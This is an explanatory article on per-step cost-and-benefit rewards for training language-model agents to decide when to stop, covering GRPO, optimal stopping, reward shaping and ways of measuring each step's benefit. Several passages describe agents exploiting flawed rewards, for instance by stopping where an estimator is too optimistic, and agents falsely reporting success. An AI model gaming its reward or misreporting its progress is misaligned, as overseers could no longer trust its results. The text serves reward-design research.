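# Per-step cost-and-benefit rewards for training language-model agents to stop on their own

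## What does it mean for a language-model agent to stop?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a search engine, a command line or the controls of a simulated robot. The model writes an action, a program called the harness carries it out and appends the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next action. Each such round is a step. The loop runs until the model ends it or the harness cuts it off, and either can happen at the wrong moment. Researchers have therefore tried to train the model to decide when to stop, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a program scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One version rewards each step for what it adds to the expected result, minus the step's cost.

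### The loop and its endings

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to answer questions using a Wikipedia search tool. One test question was "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" The trained model first searched for the fragrance and found that the singer was Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and retrieved a passage that gave it as McComb, Mississippi. The text now contained everything the model needed, but it searched a third time, for the location of McComb, before giving the correct answer.

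Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification, but it looks at least as much like a mistake. Just before that search, the model wrote that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, and that it now needed to find out which city and state that is.

This run ended because the model wrote an answer. That move is the stop action, and it is the only ending that the model itself chooses. A run can also end at a cap, a fixed limit that the harness enforces. Jin and colleagues allowed four actions by default, and the answer counts as one of them, so three searches and an answer used up the allowance exactly. A fourth search would have ended the run with no answer at all. (In the prompt, they nonetheless told the model that it could search as often as it wanted.)

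The remaining possibility is a rule in the harness that depends on the state of the run and not just its length. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, built one for agents in simulated households and games. After every action, the harness sends the agent's language model a separate query asking whether the run should end, and stops the run if the answer is yes.

### What an outcome reward pays for

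In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next action, including stopping. A complete run from question to end is an episode. A reward is a number that the training program gives for an action or a finished run, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Some set-ups discount later rewards, which makes a slow success worth less than a quick one. Jin and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, so later rewards count in full. They used a pure outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for intermediate steps.

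Policy-gradient training uses such scores to adjust the model's parameters. The model plays many episodes, and training makes actions from better-than-expected episodes more probable and actions from worse ones less probable. Only text that the model wrote counts in this adjustment; Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved passages.

"Better than expected" needs a yardstick, and Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes it from other attempts at the same task. The program runs one question several times, five times in the GRPO variant of *Search-R1*, and compares each run with the group:

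advantage of a run = its return − the average return of the group

The usual version also divides by the spread of the returns. Suppose three of five runs on the perfume question end in the right answer. The average is 0.6, so before that division each correct run has an advantage of +0.4 and each wrong one −0.6. Every action in a run gets that run's advantage, so a needless third search gets the same advantage as the search that found the singer.

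With a looser cap, one of the correct runs might take three calls and another thirty. Both would receive a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.4, so training would reinforce the twenty-seven extra calls along with the useful ones. If all five runs are correct, every advantage is zero and training does not reduce any waste they contain. *CRISP* (2026) raises the same problem and proposes a different reward for search agents. The GRPO formula that Jin and colleagues use averages over the words of each run, so a long correct run reinforces each of its words slightly less than a short one does. But this averaging also weakens the correction of long wrong runs, and it does not penalize individual steps.

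In practice, agents tend to take more steps as training goes on, although the argument so far predicts indifference to length. This is presumably because one more search sometimes rescues an answer and is not penalised. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on an outcome reward alone. By about the fiftieth training update, the agent searched in almost every run, even where the model could have answered from memory. The share of searches made after the agent already had sufficient evidence kept rising, to about half.

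Some recent designs do not treat this as a fault. The training prompt in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) still allows the model unlimited searches, and *LexiHorizon* (2026) rewards extra ones. If a run earns credit for its answer, it gets a bonus of 0.5% of that credit per tool call, up to 15% at thirty calls, so the thirty-call success earns more than the three-call one. *LexiHorizon* justifies the bonus on the grounds that some evidence only turns up after many reformulated queries. That is a fair reason to encourage more calls in hard searches, but not for the perfume question.

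### How much work comes after the task is done

In software tasks, an experimenter can test every intermediate state of the code. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) examined about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects. They used two harnesses, the minimal mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate SWE-agent. Each run produces a set of edits to the code, called a patch. Tests hidden from the agent determine whether the patch solves the issue. Yang and colleagues recovered the patch as it stood after each command, ran the hidden tests on the intermediate versions, and added up the token cost to reach each one.

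They used these records to work out what a stopper with hindsight would have saved. This stopper can end a run at any passing self-test, meaning a point where the agent runs the project's own tests and sees them pass, or at the run's actual end. It chooses the earliest of these points at which the patch also passes the hidden tests. If there is no such point, it chooses the earliest one available. Because the actual end is always an option, it never solves fewer tasks than the full runs did.

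| Model | Harness | Cost saved with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | SWE-agent | 57% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | mini-SWE-agent | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 17–19% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | mini-SWE-agent | 8% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Gemma-4 (two sizes), GLM-4.7-Flash | mini-SWE-agent | at most 5% |

The first two rows are for the same model, so the harness alone more than doubles the possible saving. With mini-SWE-agent, 60% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs include a passing self-test. After the first pass, the model issues another 18 commands, which account for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80–87% of them it submits the patch unchanged. With SWE-agent, 90% of runs include a passing self-test, and 66% of the cost of those runs comes after the first pass.

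The last row understates how much surplus work those models did. They saw a passing self-test in at most 6% of their runs, so the hindsight stopper had almost no points at which to stop. Qwen3-Coder issued only 34 recognisable test commands in 230 runs and checked its fixes with its own scripts instead. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) counted steps from the first correct patch onwards, whether or not the agent had any sign that the patch was correct. For Qwen3-Coder in mini-SWE-agent, a median of 37% of the steps in a successful run came after that point.

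Cim and colleagues also tested two commercial models in a third harness, OpenHands. The median share of steps taken after the first correct patch was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna. Continuing can also do harm: across their settings, 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch later broke it and ended unsolved.

These figures are all upper bounds because they depend on hidden tests that agents can't consult while working. An agent's own tests are less reliable. When Yang and colleagues' detector registered a passing self-test, the patch still failed the hidden tests in about 30% of runs. A careful programmer would also do some further checking, and checking makes up 48–63% of the steps that Cim and colleagues counted after the fix.

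Yang and colleagues therefore tried a rule that uses only information the agent can see. Under this rule, the agent submits once the tests have passed twice on an unchanged patch. On 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the rule saved 23% of the cost, and the share of solved tasks fell by an estimated 1.0 percentage point. They had set the largest acceptable drop at 2 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a larger one.

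Asking the model whether to submit did not work. At its first passing self-test, Qwen3.6-27B agreed to submit in 6–7% of 439 cases. In 61–72% of the cases where it continued, the patch was already correct. Fine-tuning did better. Yang and colleagues trained the model on its own runs, cut off where the two-pass rule would have ended them, and then ran it without the rule. Over six training seeds, the model saved 30% of the cost and lost 1.2 points on average, though the results again do not settle whether the true loss is under 2 points. The model learned to imitate a rule, with no reward involved, but this shows that a model can learn when to stop from examples.

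### Stopping too soon

An agent can also stop too early, which saves tokens but fails the task. On the perfume question, a comparison model that Jin and colleagues had trained without a search tool guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston", which scores zero.

Agents with every tool available also do this. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max received a multi-stage research task. It wrote a hypothesis, a way to falsify it, and a message that it was ready for the next instruction. It then ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds, without running any experiments. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents acting in simulated physical environments, the agent had made no measurable progress on the task in 65–88% of false reports of success.

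The same model can be prone both to stopping too early and to failing to stop. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked agents to write whole software repositories and counted a stop as early if the agent declared itself finished within 100 turns, a crude criterion since it ignores the quality of the work. Qwen3-Thinking stopped early on 49.0% of tasks and never declared itself finished on another 46.2%, so it avoided both errors on only about one task in twenty. GPT-5 mostly failed to declare itself finished (84.5% of tasks, with early stops on 13.4%), while Claude Sonnet 4 almost never made either error. These models are now old, but *KARL* (2026) reports the same mixture in a newer search agent trained by reinforcement learning. In one run the agent had the correct answer at step 7 but made more than ten further searches. In another it gave up after 13 queries, although its results already contained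 the necessary evidence and only a calculation remained.

Pushing a model to stop earlier can therefore greatly reduce its success rate. When Lu and colleagues added an exit instruction to the prompt of Mistral-24B in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the model's success rate fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Average run length fell from 25.9 steps to 17.4, but the number of steps they classed as redundant fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. With their separate yes-or-no check instead, success was 57.5%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the check lowered success from 15.6% to 3.3%, while the exit instruction lowered it to 11.1%.

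Stopping a coding agent early can lose correct solutions. In SWE-agent, between the first passing self-test and the end of the run, 24 failing patches became correct and 3 correct ones broke. Stopping at that first pass would have saved 59.9% of the cost and lost 5.4 points. A cap on run length does worse. Yang and colleagues evaluated a cap at the 75th percentile of normal run length in mini-SWE-agent, where runs that reached the cap submitted nothing. It saved 13–21% of the cost and lost 8–16 points (under a scoring method they later corrected for their main results). They also fine-tuned a control model on stops placed at random earlier commands, and it learned to give up, solving 2.2% of its tasks.

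An outcome reward partly discourages this second error. A premature wrong answer returns 0 where a longer run might have returned 1, so GRPO makes it less likely, provided that at least one run in the group kept going and succeeded. An outcome reward does not discourage stopping late on a correct answer. Tang and colleagues tried the obvious fix, a fixed penalty for every search. Searches fell sharply, but accuracy dropped below that of the agent trained on outcomes alone, and training collapsed at around update 250. The penalty was the same for the search that finds the singer as for the one that looks up McComb again, even though the decision to search should depend on how much the search can still add relative to the resources it uses, and the two differ in this respect.

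## When is one more step worth its cost?

A stopping rule has to weigh what the next step is likely to add against what it costs, and that requires a common unit. With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, the value of stopping is the probability that an answer given now would be correct. The step price uses the same unit, so at a price of 0.05 a step has to raise the chance of success by five percentage points to pay for itself. An agent should continue only if

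expected value after the next step − step price > value of stopping now

After that step the agent can again stop or continue, and "value after the next step" means the value of the better option. The definition is therefore recursive. The value at any point in a run is the larger of the value of stopping there and the value after the best next step minus that step's cost. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem, and an equation of this form a Bellman equation.

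Take a question that the agent would answer correctly 40% of the time without any searching. Further steps help, but each helps less than the one before. At a price of 0.05 the figures are:

| Steps taken | Chance of success | Gain from this step | Gain minus price | Chance of success minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | – | – | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.15 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.12 | +0.07 | 0.62 |
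| 3 | 0.76 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.57 |

The agent should stop after two steps. The third and fourth steps still make the answer slightly more reliable, so a reward based only on the outcome would favour taking them. With a penalty of 0.03 per step, the third step becomes worth taking, for a net gain of 0.01. With a penalty of 0.15, only the first step is worth taking.

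The chances in the table are averages, because the agent has to decide whether to take a step before it sees what the step returns. The second step might raise the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.90 in half of all runs and lower it to 0.54 in the other half, which averages 0.72. Another search can add at most 0.10 after the good result, but it may well be worth taking after the bad one. The best number of steps therefore differs between runs of the same question, and a fixed cap can't adjust for that.

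### Where the rule comes from

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945 lets a statistician decide after each observation whether to accept one hypothesis, accept its rival or keep observing. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives a similar, small decision problem. One option succeeds half the time. The other's success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds, and the decision maker can run simulated trials of it, with a penalty for each trial. Every success doubles the odds that the uncertain option is the better one, and every failure halves them. When the penalty is small enough, the best policy keeps sampling while the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. The policy ignores how many trials have already been run, so sampling can continue indefinitely if the two counts stay that close, although the probability of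 a long run falls exponentially with its length.

However, Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's expected number of further computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost per computation. In the example above, perfect information would add at most 0.60 to the starting chance of 0.40, so at a cost of 0.05 per step an optimal agent takes at most twelve steps on average. If it took more, its expected cost would exceed the most it could gain, and it would do better to answer at once.

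Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) added the question of where to look next. A searcher faces closed boxes, each with a known opening cost and known odds for the prize inside, and may keep only one prize. Weitzman assigned each box a reservation value, which is the prize already in hand at which the expected gain from opening the box equals its cost. The searcher opens the boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops once the best prize found exceeds the reservation values of all unopened boxes. This rule works because the boxes are independent, whereas the result of one search query usually changes what the next is worth.

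In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to computation, for example to how long a game-playing program should think before it moves. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved. Stopping has a value of zero, so the program acts when no computation has a positive value. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) gives nearly the same definition but subtracts only the cost of the first computation, which is correct only if the improvement already has the later costs subtracted.

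Deciding whether to think further also takes thought, which creates a regress. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out that this decision is often harder than the original problem. They propose optimising the agent's program as a whole instead of each deliberation separately. Using reinforcement learning to train a stop action fits that proposal well, because most of the calculation happens during training and the model only has to choose its next action when it is used.

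### Paying for each step

The per-step net reward turns the stopping condition into something a training program can pay out. Write v(t) for the chance that an answer after t steps would be correct, and c for the step price. The step from t to t+1 then earns

r(t) = v(t+1) − v(t) − c

Over a run that stops after T steps, the rewards add up to

[v(1) − v(0) − c] + [v(2) − v(1) − c] + … + [v(T) − v(T−1) − c] = v(T) − v(0) − cT

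Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last values remain. This is called a telescoping sum. In the example, the first two steps earn 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22, which equals 0.72 − 0.40 − 0.10.

The starting value v(0) is fixed before the agent acts, so it can't affect which policy is best. The final value v(T) is the expected outcome reward when the agent stops. A policy that maximises the expected sum of net rewards therefore also maximises the expected outcome reward minus the total cost. An experimenter could instead give a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of the run, subtract 0.05 for every step, and have the same optimal policy.

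The two versions differ in how quickly and precisely they assign credit to each step. The end-of-run version gives a correct four-step run a single score of 0.80. To learn that the last two steps weren't worth taking, training has to compare runs of different lengths. Stopping after two steps instead of four raises the expected score by only 0.05, while individual outcomes vary between 0 and 1, so by a rough calculation it takes about 600 runs of each length for the difference to reach two standard errors. The per-step version assigns −0.01 and −0.04 directly to the two steps responsible, provided that the program can measure v(t) accurately enough, which is itself a hard problem.

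The proof also fails if the reward counts gains but ignores losses. Suppose a misleading document lowers the chance of success from 0.72 to 0.40 and the next search restores it. With the full reward, this detour earns −0.10, the penalty for two steps. If the program replaces negative gains with zero, the same detour earns +0.22, and training would encourage the agent to lower its chance of success and then restore it.

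Errors in the estimates partway through a run cancel out of the total reward, because an overestimate makes one step look too good and the next one too bad by the same amount. An overestimate of v(T) has no later step to cancel it, so the agent can increase its reward by stopping wherever the estimator is too optimistic. Giving the stop action its own reward, equal to the actual outcome minus the estimate of v(T), fixes this. The total is then the outcome minus v(0) minus cT, however bad the estimates were.

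### Shaping and discounting

This remedy is an instance of a general theorem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide a learner. They let a function Φ, called the potential, assign a number to every state and considered an extra reward of the form

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

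where γ is the discount factor. Adding F leaves the optimal policy unchanged whatever potential the designer picks, as long as the potential is zero once the episode has ended. If γ is 1 and the potential is the estimated chance of success, F is exactly the marginal benefit. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: any other kind of addition can make the optimal policy worse in some environment, unless one assumes more about that environment. The step price is such an addition, since the agent never gets it back at the end of the run. It changes the optimum, and that is its purpose.

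Some learners keep a running estimate of each action's value, called a Q-value. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that shaping such a learner's rewards with a potential produces the same updates as adding the potential to its initial Q-values. Shaping therefore gives the learner a head start without changing its goal. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so the result applies to language-model agents only by analogy.

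With a discount factor γ below 1, plain differences in the chance of success no longer cancel when summed. If the chance rises by 0.30 at one step and falls by 0.30 ten steps later, an agent with γ = 0.95 keeps a net reward of about 0.12 despite making no overall progress. The form that Ng and colleagues give fixes this, because its discounted sum telescopes to γ^T v(T) − v(0). But success then loses value with every step of delay. At γ = 0.95, a step that changes nothing reduces the reward by 0.038 if the chance of success is 0.76 and by 0.02 if it is 0.40, in addition to the explicit step penalty. Discounting thus adds a second penalty that grows with the chance of success. Setting γ to 1, as Jin and colleagues did for their search agent, leaves only the explicit penalty.

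### A fixed value for stopping

Stopping adds nothing to the sum of net rewards because they already account for what the agent has achieved. Russo, Lee and colleagues make this precise in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026). They train small neural networks, not language models, to take noisy measurements, decide when to stop and then report an estimate. In one task, the network looks for the highest copper concentration in a region using as few soil measurements as possible. The estimate must be close enough to the truth with a required probability.

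In the predecessor of this method, *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025), the value of stopping depends on the current chance of being right. A learner then needs one estimate for stopping and another for continuing, and an error in either can change the decision. Russo and colleagues consider a reward of −1 per measurement plus λ times the change in the probability of success, where λ is the number of measurements that success is worth. Dividing by λ gives the per-step net reward, with 1/λ subtracted for each step. They prove the telescoping result for this reward and show that the value of stopping is always zero, so the agent should continue if and only if the best continuation has a positive value.

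That leaves a single number to learn, and only its sign matters for the decision. The number is the expected sum of all the net rewards still to come, not just the next step's, assuming that the agent acts optimally from then on.

The training procedure in the body of Russo and colleagues' paper doesn't use this simplification. It learns separate values for stopping and continuing and compares them, so the experiments support learned stopping in general, while the support for the zero-value version comes from the proof. Networks that learned which measurements to take met their accuracy targets on all four synthetic tasks. They also met the 90% target on copper data from regions held out of training, using fewer measurements than the standard optimisation methods, which missed it. On a linear problem, they needed more measurements than a specialised algorithm that is optimal for it. The accuracy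 guarantee holds on average over the kinds of task seen in training, and accuracy can fall if later tasks differ substantially.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

An agent that checks only whether the next step's gain exceeds its penalty can stop too early. This check works in the example with shrinking gains, but suppose the first step adds nothing and the second adds 0.40. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, the net rewards are −0.05 and +0.35. The agent never takes the first step, even though the two steps together would earn +0.30.

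When a question needs several facts, a step often adds little by itself but makes a later step useful. In the perfume question, identifying the singer may barely improve the answer if the model doesn't know where she was born, but the model can then use her name to search for her birthplace. Similarly, running a command that reproduces a bug can help a coding agent find the fix, even though the command itself doesn't fix anything.

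In *Selecting Computations*, Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the short-sighted rule would continue, the optimal policy continues too, so the rule's only possible error is to stop too early. They also prove that if the rule would stop now and at every point the run could still reach, then stopping now is optimal. This condition holds after step two in the first example, assuming that the gains keep shrinking. It also arises when someone samples an option with an unknown success rate to compare it with a known one, since each new sample moves the estimate less than the last. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand and each sample costs 0.01, the optimal policy never takes more than 22 samples.

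Researchers use the one-step rule anyway because it takes much less computation. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) adopts it for a planner that decides when to stop thinking, and acknowledges that the rule overlooks opportunities for later improvement. Di Gioia (2026), in *Cognitive Friction*, uses it for tool-using agents. The controller estimates how much each available query would reduce uncertainty, subtracts a penalty for delay and network load, and stops when no query has a positive net value. Di Gioia also tried giving some weight to later queries. In a simulated medical-diagnosis task this made no difference, because the value of continuing beyond the next query was zero throughout. The simulation penalizes delay heavily, however, so the result is weak evidence about long searches where each step carries a small penalty.

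Per-step rewards don't by themselves make an agent ignore later gains. If training credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, the first step, useless on its own, receives −0.05 + 0.35 = +0.30. But the agent has to try the second step often enough to learn this. If it usually stops after the first, it will mostly receive −0.05 and learn not to begin.

### Learning from the gap between stopping and continuing

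Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, apply this reasoning to choosing how many of the available tools to give an agent before a run. Each tool takes up context and may cost money or expose private data. A separate component ranks the tools by relevance, and a small classifier then goes down the list and decides how many to include. The payoff is 1 if the selection includes every tool the task requires and 0 otherwise, minus λ times the total cost of the selected tools, where λ converts tool cost into units of task success.

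At each position in the list, Feng and colleagues define a gap, the payoff of stopping there minus the best payoff available at any later position. A negative gap means the classifier should continue. Because the comparison covers all later positions, it accounts for a valuable tool that comes after a useless one. By their regret theorem, the payoff a stopping rule loses compared with the best possible stopping point equals the sum of the gap sizes at the positions where the rule decided wrongly.

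In the first example, the payoffs after zero to four steps were 0.40, 0.55, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.57, which gives gaps of −0.22, −0.07, +0.01 and +0.04 at the first four positions. A rule that stops after one step makes one mistake and loses 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07, the size of the gap at that position. A rule that takes all four steps makes two mistakes, of 0.01 and 0.04, and loses 0.05. Stopping before the first step loses 0.22. Feng and colleagues weight each training example by the size of its gap, rather than counting all errors equally, because some mistakes lose much more than others.

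The gaps are calculated from past tasks for which the required tools are known. In use, the classifier has only relevance scores, costs and its position in the list. The "best later payoff" is chosen with hindsight, so on average it is at least as high as anything a real rule could obtain, which biases the training target somewhat towards continuing.

Feng and colleagues also derive a marginal rule for comparing only two options, stopping now or adding one more tool and then stopping. Adding the tool is worthwhile if

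(expected value with the tool − expected value without it) / cost of the tool ≥ λ

With the all-or-nothing payoff, the numerator is the probability that the next tool is the only required one still missing, so an accurate estimate of whether the current tools suffice doesn't settle the decision. Suppose they suffice with probability 0.60 in each of two tasks. In the first, the next tool is the only one that can be missing, so adding it raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 1.00. In the second, two tools are missing whenever any are, so adding only the next one gains nothing. The marginal rule therefore favors adding the next tool in the first task and stopping in the second. The second task also has the same structure as the earlier counterexample, since adding both tools at 0.05 each would yield a net +0.30.

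An agent that is certain its tools suffice should stop, because another tool would add nothing. Stopping can also be right when the agent is certain they don't suffice, because completing the set may cost more than success is worth. When costs differ, the more relevant tool can be the worse choice. For example, if tools contribute independently and each unit of cost is weighted by λ = 0.3, adding a tool worth 0.8 that costs 4 units gives a net loss of 0.4, while adding one worth 0.5 that costs 1 unit gives a net gain of 0.2.

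Feng and colleagues compared their classifier with one that estimates whether the current tools suffice and stops when that estimate passes a tuned threshold. They used 1,343 tasks from five benchmarks and set λ to 0.12. The table gives the average payoff for each classifier and for stopping at the best point in hindsight.

| Benchmark and number of tasks | Threshold on sufficiency | Trained on the gap | Best in hindsight |
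|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail, equal tool costs (67) | 0.352 | 0.400 | 0.513 |
| τ-bench Retail, unequal tool costs (67) | 0.281 | 0.331 | 0.450 |
| MCP-Atlas, unequal costs (495) | 0.195 | 0.226 | 0.337 |
| WorkBench, unequal costs (639) | 0.617 | 0.660 | 0.772 |
| τ²-bench Telecom, unequal costs (114) | −0.173 | −0.001 | 0.154 |
| τ²-bench Airline, unequal costs (28) | 0.486 | 0.483 | 0.727 |

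(For MCP-Atlas they used a simpler version of the classifier and gave partial credit for incomplete selections.)

The gap-trained classifier does better on every dataset except the small Airline set, though simple rules sometimes come close. Giving every task the same number of tools yields −0.006 on Telecom, practically the same result, and a tuned threshold on relevance per unit of cost reaches 0.644 on WorkBench. The classifier's advantage over the sufficiency threshold grows as tool costs rise. On Retail, the advantage appears in all 25 combinations of price level and cost spread that Feng and colleagues tried, and is statistically clear in 24. However, they assumed the tool costs on Retail rather than measuring them. Predicting the size of the gap directly works about as well as classifying its sign, so the gain seems to come from the choice of target. The method also needs clean training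 labels. It keeps its advantage when about 5% of the labels for required tools are wrong, but is at a disadvantage when 10% are wrong.

All the payoffs in the table come from replaying recorded data. In a live test on Retail, a language model handled simulated customers with either all seven information tools or only the selected ones. It solved 58% of tasks with all seven and 67% with the selection, which averaged 4.4 tools. The difference could be due to chance, and the test was too small to establish that the reduced set is no worse. Success was also 67% when Feng and colleagues supplied exactly the required tools, but fell to 24% when they removed one of those tools. The classifier makes its whole selection before any tool has run, so the selection can't depend on what a search returns, and the language model takes no part in the decision.

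## How can the benefit of a single step be measured?

The per-step net reward depends on v(t), the chance that an answer given after t steps would be correct, which nobody can observe. A finished run yields only one right or wrong answer, from one stopping point. Finding out what the agent would have answered two steps earlier requires going back and making it answer there. Training programs therefore use substitutes for v(t). Some compare the run with a known correct answer, so they work only in training. Others use only the contents of the run, so an agent or its harness could also compute them on a new question.

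### Measures that need the correct answer

The most direct substitute is the answer-now branch. The program saves the run before a step and has the model answer several times from that point. It then lets the model take the step and repeats the test. The increase in the share of correct answers estimates the step's marginal benefit.

*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) is a benchmark built from such branches. On a question about Leonard Nathan's birthplace, the model was right in one of four attempts without further searching and in all four with it, so the estimated gain was 0.75. In most of the benchmark, the branch that continues searching allows up to three more searches, so the gain measures the benefit of the whole continuation, not of a single step. To isolate a single step, Ning and colleagues took 320 test questions and saved each run just after the model had written a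 query, then either cancelled or executed that query before making the model answer.

Each branch requires generating a full answer, which averages about 1,100 tokens in this benchmark. A ten-step run with four answers at every point, including the start, needs 44 extra answers. The estimates can also be biased. A model that has only answered when it was ready may answer badly when the program interrupts it, which makes the early values too low and the next steps look too useful. The choice of grader also matters. In one test by Ning and colleagues, a fitted predictor of the gain did better than a constant guess when the grader accepted equivalent wordings and worse when it required an exact match. Both differences were statistically clear.

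It is much cheaper to append the correct answer to the transcript and read off the probability that a model assigns to it, once before the step and once after. *A²TGPO* (2026) uses the model in training for this, at the price of one extra pass through the network per step and no generated text. *CIGPO* (2026) uses a frozen reference model, so the scores don't drift as the agent learns, and takes logarithms:

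gain = log p(correct answer | evidence after the step) − log p(correct answer | evidence before it)

With the logarithm, a rise in the answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 earns a reward of 0.69, the same as a rise from 0.45 to 0.90, although the first adds one percentage point and the second adds 45. A single per-step penalty therefore can't suit both. *A²TGPO* avoids the logarithm but adjusts the probability for the answer's length. If it uses the usual geometric average, a three-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5, although the probability of producing all three is 0.125. Both measures can also miss a correct answer that the model would word differently. Both methods reward intermediate steps for their gain and the last step for the score of the final answer, without subtracting a per-step penalty.

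Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, deal with the wording problem by sampling. The model writes 12 answers with the retrieved evidence and 12 without it. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one answer. The reward for a search is

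r = log p(correct group | with evidence) − log p(correct group | without evidence)

This requires generating 24 answers per search and comparing them. Estimates from 12 samples differed from those based on 64 by less than 0.02 on average, though the 64-sample estimates also contain errors.

The baseline in this formula is the question without any retrieved material, not the transcript before the search. The formula therefore measures how useful the evidence is rather than what the latest step added, and a second search that returns the same passage as the first can earn the same reward again.

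The full reward is 1 for a correct answer plus λ times the average of r over the run's searches. On seven question-answering benchmarks, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 34.6% with λ = 0.6 and 29.9% with λ = 0, which leaves only the outcome reward. Settings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 gave 32.7%, 31.5%, 30.4% and 32.0%. These are all higher than the result for λ = 0, but the uneven changes between neighbouring settings suggest that some of the lead at 0.6 is luck. Responses were also about 30% shorter than with the outcome reward alone. Averaging over searches may contribute to this, because a search with a low gain lowers the average, but the reward does not penalize each step and the experiment did not test stopping.

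### Stopping where recall levels off

For search agents, a program can measure recall instead of checking answers. Recall is the share of the documents needed for a question that the agent has retrieved so far. Computing it takes very little work, but someone has to know which documents the question needs. *FrugalRAG* (Java, Koundinyan and colleagues, 2025) defines the best stopping point h* as the first search at which recall reaches a target τ. According to a conference summary of the method, *Teaching models when to stop searching improves RL sample efficiency*, τ is the highest recall the model reached on that question before reinforcement learning. Documents that the model can't find therefore don't count against it.

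The reward depends on the distance between the actual stop and h*, as a fraction Δ of the maximum number of searches B:

- stopping exactly at h* earns R_max + α · h*/B, so a perfect stop on a longer search earns slightly more
- stopping late earns log((1 − Δ)/Δ), limited to the range from −R_max to R_max
- stopping before recall reaches τ earns the same expression with the actual stop replaced by B, and never more than zero

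Suppose the limit is ten searches, recall levels off at the second, and R_max is large enough not to matter.

| Where the agent stops | Reward |
|---|---|
| Search 2 | R_max + 0.2α |
| Search 3 | 2.20 |
| Search 4 | 1.39 |
| Search 7 | 0 |
| Search 10 | −1.39 |
| Before recall reaches τ | −1.39 |

This is a single reward at the end of the run, and it doesn't depend on how much money or time a search takes. The agent loses the whole bonus for a perfect stop if it makes a third search. On this question, giving up early is penalized as much as using all ten searches. If h* were 6, giving up would earn zero, so the penalty for giving up is weakest on the questions where the agent has the most left to find.

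Java and colleagues first train the model to search widely, then apply this reward in a second stage. When they trained for both aims at once, the models either searched too much or stopped too early. They report that the two-stage method nearly halved the amount of retrieval on questions that need several documents, while performing competitively with only 1,000 training examples. The trained model searched more on BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder benchmark that it had not seen in training, so it had not simply learned to make a fixed number of searches.

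Recall gives equal credit for each needed document, which can help or mislead. Hu and colleagues examined a question about where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed. One document names the band, Buzzcocks, and another gives the city. Together, the two documents raised the correct answer's score by more than the sum of their separate effects. An answer-now branch after the first document may therefore show little benefit, while recall gives full credit for half the evidence. But a model can find a document and fail to use it. On WebDetective, a benchmark of long searches, Hu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.89 for having sufficient knowledge but answered only 30% of questions correctly. Recall also rewards finding documents whose contents the model already knew.

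### Measures available while the agent works

Hu and colleagues start from the idea that a program can measure how uncertain the model is even without a correct answer. If b(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y, its uncertainty can be measured by the entropy −Σ b(y) log b(y). Entropy is zero when the model is certain and largest when it gives every possible answer the same probability. The information gain of a step is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it.

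If a reasoner updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the expected gain from a search is never negative. Before the search, the average of the beliefs the reasoner might end up with must equal its current belief, or it should already have changed its mind. Because entropy is concave, the average entropy of those possible later beliefs can't exceed the entropy of the current belief.

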